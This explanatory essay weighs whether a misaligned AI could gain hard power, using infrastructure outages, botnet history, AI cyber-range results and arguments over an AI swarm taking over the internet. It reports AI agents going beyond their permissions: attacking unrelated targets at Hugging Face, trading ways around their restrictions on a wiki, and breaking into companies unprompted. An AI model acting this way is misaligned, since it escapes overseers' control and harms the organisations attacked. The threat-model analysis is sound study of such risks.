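Steckler grants that a powerful enough AI might overcome any single obstacle. He mainly argues that it would have to overcome all of them, and that the combined chance is small. The numbers below are invented to test that reasoning, not to estimate the actual risk.

If a route to hard power depends on five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An AI with three independent routes of this kind would have about a 9% chance of succeeding by at least one of them, which is higher but still low.

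The result changes if the conditions have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that someone builds a very capable AI. If someone does, each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and if not, each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance that all five hold is now about 30%, almost ten times the first figure.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of success |
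|---|---|
| One route, five independent conditions at 50% each | 3% |
| Three independent routes of that kind | 9% |
| One route, all five conditions more likely if a very capable AI exists | 30% |
| Three such routes, all more likely if the same AI exists | 47% |

People who expect a very capable AI to find a way past every obstacle are effectively using the lower half of the table. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes the strongest version of their claim, that AI directed towards that goal could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even against the combined forces of the world. Multiplying the guesses for each obstacle cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about whether those guesses are independent.

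For an AI to seize an army's weapons, the army would have to buy autonomous weapons in large numbers, run them on general-purpose models and put a compromised model in many of them. It would also have to lose the ability to cut the model off, and have too little left to fight with. A more capable AI would make some of these conditions more likely, because it would be better at hiding in the weapons and resisting removal. Greater capability might make generals want the weapons more, but it would not make Congress fund them or enable factories to build them overnight. Some conditions may also make others less likely, since an AI powerful enough to frighten people would give them a reason to keep it away from weapons. Steckler expects the world to become more alert to the danger during the years it would take militaries to change.

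His multiplication is less convincing for an AI that works through people. Finding the right officers, winning them over, keeping the plot secret and anticipating the government's response all depend on the same ability to understand and deceive people. A large improvement in that ability would make all these steps easier at once, without anyone having to build new weapons. For this route, a shortage of drones therefore matters less than the evidence from METR and others that today's agents conceal their actions badly and judge opponents poorly.

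## How much does society depend on computers, and what happens when they fail?

An AI that could not defeat an army might still coerce a government by stopping the computers behind payments, hospitals and electricity. The strength of that threat depends on how much people suffer when computers fail, and how soon they can repair the computers or manage without them. Several large failures since 2015 provide evidence about this. Ordinary mistakes and technical faults caused most of them, and human attackers caused the rest. There is no sign that AI agents caused any.

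### What runs on computers

| Service | What the computers do | What people can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Approve card purchases and settle debts between banks | Use cash, if they have some and shops accept it |
| Hospitals | Hold records, order tests and medicines, display scans | Write on paper and carry results by hand, treating fewer patients |
| Logistics | Track containers, schedule crews and lorries | Work from phone calls and paper lists, moving less cargo |
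| Telecoms | Route calls and data | Use radios, satellite phones or messengers |
| Water | Run pumps, monitor pressure and chlorine | Turn valves and test samples by hand |
| Electricity | Balance supply with demand, open and close breakers (switches that can cut off a line) | Send crews to work the breakers on site |

Nearly all of these services need electricity and a working network, so a long failure in one would soon affect the others. Many of their providers also depend on the same few suppliers. A cloud company runs other organisations' software and stores their data in its own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to الاقتصادية's *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026), which cites the consultancy Synergy. The three companies also account for 63% of worldwide investment in cloud infrastructure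 and 48% of its data-centre capacity. Most office computers run Microsoft's Windows, and large organisations tend to buy their security software from a few companies.

An organisation can have good reasons to choose a supplier that everyone else uses. Suppose ten hospitals each run their own system, and each system fails independently on one day in 100. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion. If they all move to one supplier whose service fails on only one day in 1,000, each hospital will have a tenth as many failures. But each failure will hit all ten at once, and no hospital will be able to take another's patients.

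### Eight failures compared

| Failure | Reach | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | No reliable figure | One to six hours |
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use at that hour | No reliable figure | Just over an hour |
| NotPetya malware, June 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | About $10 billion | About ten days at the shipping company Maersk |
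| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | About ten days for 99% of computers |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Mainland Spain and Portugal | €1.6 billion in Spain | About 16 hours |
| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | More than 3,500 companies | Insured losses of up to $581 million | About 15 hours |
| Microsoft 365 outage, November 2026 | Users in at least 74 countries and territories | Insured losses of under $100 million to $700 million | About 24 hours |
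| US air-traffic network failure, November 2026 | 1.5 million passengers | No reliable figure | Five hours, then days of delays |

The cost figures measure different things. The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate of damage worldwide. The CrowdStrike figure comes from the insurance firm Parametrix, covers only Fortune 500 companies and leaves out Microsoft. Insured losses leave out what victims pay themselves. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, explains that policies covering a supplier's failure commonly pay nothing for the first eight to twelve hours, and that some cover only malicious attacks. The full cost of the Microsoft outage was therefore higher than the table shows, but nobody has published a good estimate.

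### How one fault spreads

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers of Falcon, a program that detects intruders. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the new detection rules referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing item, it read memory outside the permitted area. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

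CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included airport check-in desks, bank terminals and hospital computers, because large organisations are the main buyers of CrowdStrike's security software. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand on each one. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. Tully and colleagues, writing in JAMA Network Open in 2025, found disrupted network services that day at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. Ortutay notes that the breadth of the failure drew attention to the world's dependence on just a few providers.

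The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began with a small fault affecting DynamoDB, a database that many services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, use. According to AWS's own review, two automated programs kept the database's internet addresses up to date in northern Virginia. One program fell behind and installed an old list of addresses. The other deleted that list as outdated, which left the database with no address. Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours. But the system that manages AWS's servers had meanwhile accumulated more unfinished work than it could handle, so customers had trouble starting new servers for much of the day.

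A week later, Microsoft accidentally changed the configuration of Azure Front Door, a service that delivers websites and applications to users around the world. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the failure affected at least one airline, an airport and a large telecoms company. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* adds that Microsoft noticed the problem within 20 minutes but did not resolve it until midnight, some eight hours after it began. In November, an automatically generated file at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, doubled in size and crashed the software that read it. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

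*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes another Cloudflare failure, in February 2026. A program for removing unused internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses before engineers stopped it, and the disruption lasted six hours. Automation lets a small team run a worldwide network, but a mistake can then spread through the network before anyone notices.

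### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

The failure of Microsoft 365, an email and office service, on 12 and 13 November was probably the largest computer outage of 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in the Windows software on its gateway servers, which stand between customers and their mailboxes. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect arrived with an update in July. Under heavy load, it made tasks inside a server block one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The defect most affected newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had tested the update on weaker ones.

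The update caused no trouble for more than three months. Servers began to fail when North America reached its busiest hours while nearly 14% of the servers were out of use and traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had moved onto the same gateways. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to a healthy one, a mechanism that normally protects customers from a single broken server. This time the extra load made the healthy server fail too, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

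Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) notes that the barriers meant to confine a failure to one region did not work. Waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as engineers restarted it, and Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not work on one that was months old. Engineers had to write a new update and bring the servers back in batches. Email could not move to a different gateway "for scale reasons".

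Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reports that the outage led a judge in Manchester to send a jury home and British police to ask people to phone because online crime reports were not arriving. Pharmacists warned of delays to prescriptions, and some banks in Hong Kong had problems. The worst harm was at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured after the outage blocked chlorine alerts, according to Okunytė's *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (2026). The hotel's safety system had come to depend on an email service, and the supplier of that service could hardly have known.

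But many essential services continued. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) quotes a Toronto hospital network as saying the outage had not affected patient care. Baltimore's city services ran normally, although email was delayed, and the UK Supreme Court could still receive documents through its own online portal.

Microsoft blamed the missing server capacity on an unrelated problem in its preliminary report, but on planned maintenance in its final one. Office Watch had reassured readers that no email was lost, but Microsoft admitted in the final report that some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

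The effects of the Microsoft 365 outage lasted until 16:10 UTC on 13 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Just over four hours later, a network failure stopped nearly all departing flights in the United States. Instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). L3Harris (2026), the contractor responsible for the network, found that two types of router were incompatible, despite years of testing. A recent upgrade from copper to fibre made the problem worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

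The US ground stop lasted about five hours, but it left aircraft and crews in the wrong places. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights over three days, and notes that the technology company HPE disputes the blame. טרבלסי (2026), in *רצף חסר תקדים*, lists two more failures that week, one in Apple's services and one on a classified US National Security Agency network. Evidently, several large systems can fail within days of each other without bringing ordinary life to a halt.

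### What human attackers have managed

Deliberate attacks are closer than accidental failures to what an AI might attempt. In 2020, the US indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over a campaign that included the NotPetya malware and attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

In the first grid attack, the intruders used infected email attachments to enter the office networks of three regional electricity companies. They spent months learning how the companies worked. On 23 December 2015 they took over the operators' screens and opened breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that relayed commands to substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

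Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had electricity again within six hours. The damage to the control systems lasted much longer, and workers were still operating some breakers manually more than two months later.

The second attack, a year later, used malware that could send commands to the breakers by itself. It cut power at one large substation near Kyiv for just over an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also meant to disable equipment that protects power lines, so that engineers hurrying to restore power might cause physical damage. A coding error apparently prevented this, so the short blackout is weaker evidence of the grid's resilience than it looks.

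Attackers spread NotPetya by hiding it in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software that many businesses in Ukraine used. Once inside a company, the malware copied itself from computer to computer using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

Maersk, which moves nearly a fifth of the world's shipping containers, lost almost its whole computer network to the NotPetya malware. Its chairman later said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that cargo volumes fell by only 20% because people did the work by hand. The recovery also depended on luck. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg's account in Wired, NotPetya destroyed every connected copy of the directory that controlled access to the network, but one copy in Ghana survived because a power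 cut had already taken it offline.

### Computers also need electricity

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the voltage had risen too high. Power plants disconnect automatically when voltage is too high to protect their equipment, and the first disconnections pushed the voltage even higher. The cascade took less than 30 seconds. The Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack.

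Batteries kept many phone masts running at first. Cloudflare measured a fall in Portugal's internet traffic of about half immediately, and of about 90% within five hours as the batteries ran down. Trains stopped between stations, and people without cash struggled to buy food. Press reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, including three members of one family who breathed fumes from a generator. Grid operators restarted the system using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power.

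Data centres have backup power, but it can fail too. Haranas describes an underground cable fault in October 2026 that cut the main supply to one of Google's data centres in London. A misconfigured controller contributed to the failure, which disrupted services at banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours. In February, a power interruption at a single data centre disrupted Microsoft's cloud services in the western United States for about 20 hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Data centres are also physical targets. In March, drones damaged several AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

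An attacker that depends on computers has a reason not to black out a whole country for long. The blackout would shut down the phones and networks the attacker used to give orders, along with any of its own machines that had no generator.

### What limits the harm

People who could work by hand made the biggest difference in Ukraine and at Maersk. Ukraine's substations still had manual switches, and its power companies still employed people who knew how to use them. Other countries may be less prepared. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American grid control systems had no manual backup. Hospital staff who trained after records became electronic may never have run a ward on paper. In Sweden, only about one shop purchase in ten involves cash, so many people would have little to spend if card payments failed.

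The cloud companies' own data centres have few staff. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* describes a failure in 2023, when a dip in the power supply stopped the cooling for two data halls. Some of Microsoft's storage equipment overheated, and the Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar completely lost service. Microsoft admitted that it had too few staff on site.

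Separate networks also limit how far a failure spreads. The CrowdStrike update did not crash computers running macOS or Linux, and the UK Supreme Court's portal stayed up while its email was down. The Iberian grid lost its connection to France during the collapse, which helped keep the power on in the rest of Europe. But organisations save money by moving different functions onto one network, as the German hotel may have done.

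The old telephone system is another separate network that is disappearing. A traditional phone draws its power from the exchange along a copper line, so it can work during a local power cut. A phone on a fibre connection relies on the home router, which stops working in a power cut unless the household has a battery. British phone companies plan to switch off their old analogue network by the end of January 2027. They can't realistically keep it for ever, because the equipment wears out and spare parts become scarce. L3Harris describes the copper lines it is replacing as "increasingly unsupportable".

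Spare servers protect against lost hardware and heavy traffic much better than against a software defect they all share. Microsoft says that without the defect, the loss of servers, the extra Teams traffic and the North American peak would together have been within normal limits. The remaining servers had enough power for the work, but they ran the same faulty software and so could fail in the same way. Protecting against a shared defect would require some servers to run different software, which costs more to build and maintain. It would also require a way to turn customers away temporarily, so that engineers could restart the system without traffic overwhelming it again.

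### Repairing systems against an opponent

In all these cases, nothing kept working to undo the repairs, an advantage that repairers might not have in a larger conflict. CrowdStrike's file failed the same way on every computer, so one set of instructions could fix millions of machines. Microsoft's defect did not change while engineers wrote their update. NotPetya spread by itself, and nobody altered it to get around Maersk's recovery. The intruders in Ukraine did try to obstruct repairs in 2015, but they attacked one industry in part of one country and did not cause another blackout until a year later.

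A more persistent opponent could break into systems again after engineers had restored them, destroy backups first, or attack the phones that repair crews use. The outcome would depend partly on whether crews could restore sites faster than the attacker disabled them. If crews could restore 100 sites a day and the attacker could disable 20, the number of broken sites would fall by 80 a day. If the attacker could disable 150, it would grow by 50 a day until people disconnected the sites from the network. No past failure gives a reliable figure for either rate, and an AI that could find new flaws quickly might disable sites faster.

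None of these failures has tested how a country would cope if it lost electricity, payments and communications together for weeks. Separate teams repaired Microsoft 365 and the air-traffic network, and each team could use working phones, buy fuel and go home to a heated house. If many sectors failed at once, they would all need the same electricians and network engineers, some of whom would be unable to reach work. Hospitals usually store enough generator fuel for a few days, and then depend on deliveries.

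Defenders could still keep services running by disconnecting equipment from the network. An intruder cannot use a network to reopen a breaker that workers have disconnected from it. With their control systems damaged, Ukraine's electricity companies were able to supply customers for months because they had enough people to staff the substations.

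## Could AI systems take over the internet and the infrastructure connected to it?

An AI that broke into computers faster than people could repair them would control a growing share of the internet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to seize the entire internet within a year. Several security specialists replied that this was close to impossible, while others said AI could do enormous damage without seizing nearly that much.

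### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and a persistent one survives its victims' attempts to remove it. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would be about 20 times the White House's estimate of the damage from the NotPetya malware.

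Amodei warned about what a swarm could do if it were as badly misaligned as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable. He did not predict that one would appear.

He gave two reasons for his concern. First, he wrote that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack, in which he saw a "fanatically devoted collective" attacking targets unrelated to its task. He rejected the idea that the attack was one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

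Some of those incidents took place on the open internet. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems and left roughly 18,000 posts on a largely dormant German programmers' wiki. They used it to trade answers and ways around their restrictions, although they were supposed to have little more than read access to the internet. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used without permission. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a library of ready-made code for programmers. The RubyGems case is more worrying than the posts on the wiki, which anyone can edit with little skill, because a malicious package can reach every program that includes it.

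Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen and seemed to be extrapolating from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That investigation did not measure how much of the internet the agents could have held. It is also unclear how many machines would count as "the entire internet", where the agents would run, and what they would do when owners began cleaning their computers.

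### The specialists' replies

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet joins many separately run networks that use different equipment and software, so a flaw in one type of router does not give access to other types. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Reading traffic, blocking it and sending commands to every machine each require a different kind of access.

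Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called the cost of running an AI swarm "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet is cheap to run because hijacked devices do the work on their owners' electricity, but an AI swarm also needs models and chips. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the developer can monitor it and cut it off. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, but the attacker still has to pay for computing.

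Cutting off the models behind an AI swarm might not fully stop an attack, because the swarm could leave ordinary malware running on the machines it had entered. That malware would be a conventional botnet that could no longer adapt to its opponents.

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they do not have to show how the concept could become reality.

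Rahul Madduluri, Notch's counterpart at the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today" and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, said even an imperfect swarm could be dangerous, because thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Dhamani, Notch, Madduluri and Nelson all work for companies that sell security products, so commercial interest does not explain why they disagree.

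Madduluri and Dhamani could both be right. The variety of networks makes it hard to control everything, but that variety offers less protection when many organisations share a supplier, as airlines and hospitals did with CrowdStrike.

Breaking into many computers through a supplier is also easier than exploiting them all. In 2020, Russian intruders hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds's network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government found that the intruders exploited about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, less than 1% of those customers. The intruders may have wanted only the most valuable targets, but human attackers also have limited time. An AI swarm with enough computing power could exploit far more break-ins at once, so past attacks may understate the damage it could do.

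### The largest botnets so far

| Botnet | Estimated size | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from 2008 | 9–15 million computers in early 2009 | Security companies blocked the web addresses it used to receive orders, but about 400,000 computers still had it in 2015 |
| Bredolab, 2009–2010 | 30 million computers | Dutch police seized 143 servers |
| Emotet, from 2014 | 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021 | Police took over its servers in January 2021, and it returned in November |
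| 911 S5, from 2014 | 19 million internet addresses | An international police operation dismantled it in May 2024 |
| Mirai, from 2016 | 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices | Its creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but other criminals reused their code |

These sizes are rough, and counting internet addresses can greatly overstate a botnet's size because one machine may use several. In 2009, researchers who briefly controlled a botnet called Torpig saw about 1.2 million addresses but only about 180,000 infected machines. Even 30 million machines would be less than 0.2% of the roughly 20 billion devices connected to the internet today.

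In 1988 a single program, the Morris worm, infected an estimated 6,000 of the about 60,000 computers then on the internet. Administrators removed it within days, and no attacker has since come close to controlling a tenth of the internet.

A botnet loses machines as owners and internet providers clean them, so it has to keep infecting new ones to maintain its size. Suppose that 10% of its machines are cleaned every day. If it gains one million machines a day, it will level off at ten million, where it loses as many as it gains. To hold a billion, it would have to gain 100 million a day or make the cleaning a hundred times slower.

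An AI swarm might be harder to shut down than earlier botnets. Police and security companies usually fought those botnets by seizing the servers that issued orders, blocking the addresses that infected machines contacted, or arresting the operators. A swarm might have no human leader to arrest, and its agents could set up new servers and rewrite their malware within hours. But its models would have to run somewhere, which would give defenders a target that earlier botnets did not offer.

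### Tests on company networks

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two, a company network with a 32-step attack and an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily each time AISI multiplied the computing power a model could use, with no sign of levelling off.

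| Test | What the AI faced | Success | Human defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network with a planted route in | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | Better-defended company network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none | None, but automated security controls |

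The newest and hardest range is Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

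GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the network, test them and build their own tools, which was new to its ranges. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so these results do not prove that the model always succeeds. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark published in June, concluded that frontier systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The twelve successes clearly make that conclusion out of date, at least for networks that nobody is guarding.

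The test's main limitation is that nobody was guarding the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. METR found current agents weak at some of these skills, particularly at concealing what they had done. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, which matters less for a rogue AI than for a criminal using the public version.

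Real networks can also be easier to enter than Zero Energy. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

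### What a very large attack would cost

The Zero Energy results allow a rough check on Lee's argument about cost. If an attacker could break into any network at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, breaking into a million would cost $168 million. If each took 15.4 hours, finishing within 30 days would require about 21,000 agents working around the clock. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a large AI company could run an operation of that size.

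A million networks would still be a small part of the internet, and the estimate leaves out failures, defenders and the cost of maintaining access. But it suggests that expense alone would not prevent an attack that caused billions of dollars in damage. A swarm using stolen computing power would not pay for it at all. Its activity would be more likely to expose it, because 21,000 agents attacking networks for a month would produce a lot of traffic on chips that someone else owns.

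An attacker could avoid a developer's monitoring by using an open model. Sabin reports that Anthropic has already seen malicious users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts open models about seven months behind the best closed ones on AISI's network ranges. If that gap held, an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability would arrive around June 2027, within the period Amodei named. AISI considers the seven-month figure fairly weak evidence because it rests on few test scenarios.

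The rate of progress is also uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a later estimate of about half that doubling time, which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outpaced. AISI did not know whether those two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

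### From an office network to a power station

Breaking into a power company's office network gives an intruder access to email, documents and passwords, but the machinery is run by other computers, called programmable logic controllers. These read sensors many times a second and operate valves, pumps and switches, while staff in a control room watch the whole process. Companies usually separate the controllers from the office network, though some leave them reachable from the internet. An intruder who reaches the controllers must still work out what each one does, in a plant that engineers may have been altering for decades.

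Stopping a power station takes much less knowledge than operating one. A wrong command can push the pressure or voltage out of its safe range, and protective equipment will then shut the plant down. Some of that equipment is mechanical and works without a computer. To operate the station, an AI would have to match its output to demand and deal with faults. It would also need the cooperation of staff, who could switch to local controls if they noticed anything strange. Running a national grid would mean doing this at hundreds of plants with different equipment.

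Expertise used to be a strong barrier. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, explains that the knowledge and effort these specialised systems demand often discouraged hackers, and that AI is dramatically lowering the barrier. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that control physical equipment.)

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's Cooling Tower range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, but a year earlier there would have been little reason to ask how often a model could succeed. In October the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents on unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met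 every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

The Booz Allen result weakens the argument that unfamiliar equipment would delay an AI for long. The Russian intruders who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 had spent months studying their targets. But moving equipment in a laboratory shows only that an AI can interfere with a process, not that it can run a plant for weeks against the wishes of the people inside it.

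People are already using AI against such systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has warned that attackers use AI-generated scripts to target industrial controllers, exploiting familiar weaknesses such as outdated software. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites this warning and a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Ukraine's companies worked some of their breakers by hand for more than two months, so many operators elsewhere may be less able to outlast an attack. In its *Cyber chief* announcement (November 2026), the NCSC said it expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

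### The December discovery in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies had told the US government before the announcement.

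Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves where they come from. When a computer installs an update, it checks a digital signature to confirm that the update came from the software's maker. An attacker who could forge such signatures could pass off malicious software as genuine on many kinds of machine. That would undermine Dhamani's argument from variety, because different networks rely on the same few algorithms.

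Nothing yet made public shows that the discovery goes that far. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the weaknesses do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate threat. But it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

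Keeping such discoveries secret will protect people for only a limited time. Two companies made them separately, so others may too, and a sufficiently capable rogue AI could do so without access to their work. The remedy is to switch to the newer standards, which both companies plan to do in the first half of 2027. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. Old industrial controllers will be among the hardest machines to switch because many are hard to update.

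### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Software companies can use AI to find flaws in their products before attackers use it to find them. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that by November 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He still expected many more attacks, because AI can now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years.

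A fix developed in the laboratory protects a computer only once its owner installs it. A company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, but Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. A hospital that must test every update on its medical equipment will struggle to patch that quickly.

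Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI favours attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server. If a hospital's security agent crashes one of the hospital's servers, it causes the harm it was meant to prevent, so managers want a person to approve its actions.

AI already helps with defence where its mistakes do less harm. National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 security issues in its own products through AI-assisted testing. AISI found configuration errors in its own cloud systems the same way. Its results were clearest when people put more work into the process, which suggests that organisations with few security staff will gain less from the same tools.

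The number of attacks has started to reflect the new abilities, though only partly. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of fixes. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses involved was new, and the AI agents' tools gave attackers no abilities they would otherwise have lacked.

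Defenders keep some advantages even against a more capable AI model. They own the machines, can compare them with clean backups and can disconnect them. For now, attackers have the advantage if they only want to cause damage, because one success in many attempts is enough. Lasting control is harder because the attacker has to keep succeeding on every machine it means to hold, while owners, software makers and internet providers all work to remove it.

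### Disruption, lasting control or rule

The evidence supports taking severe disruption seriously now. AI agents can break into a reasonably well-defended network that nobody is watching and interfere with industrial equipment in a laboratory. In July, they broke into real companies without anyone telling them to. Madduluri's estimate of many billions of dollars in damage is plausible, because NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure each cost billions without any AI.

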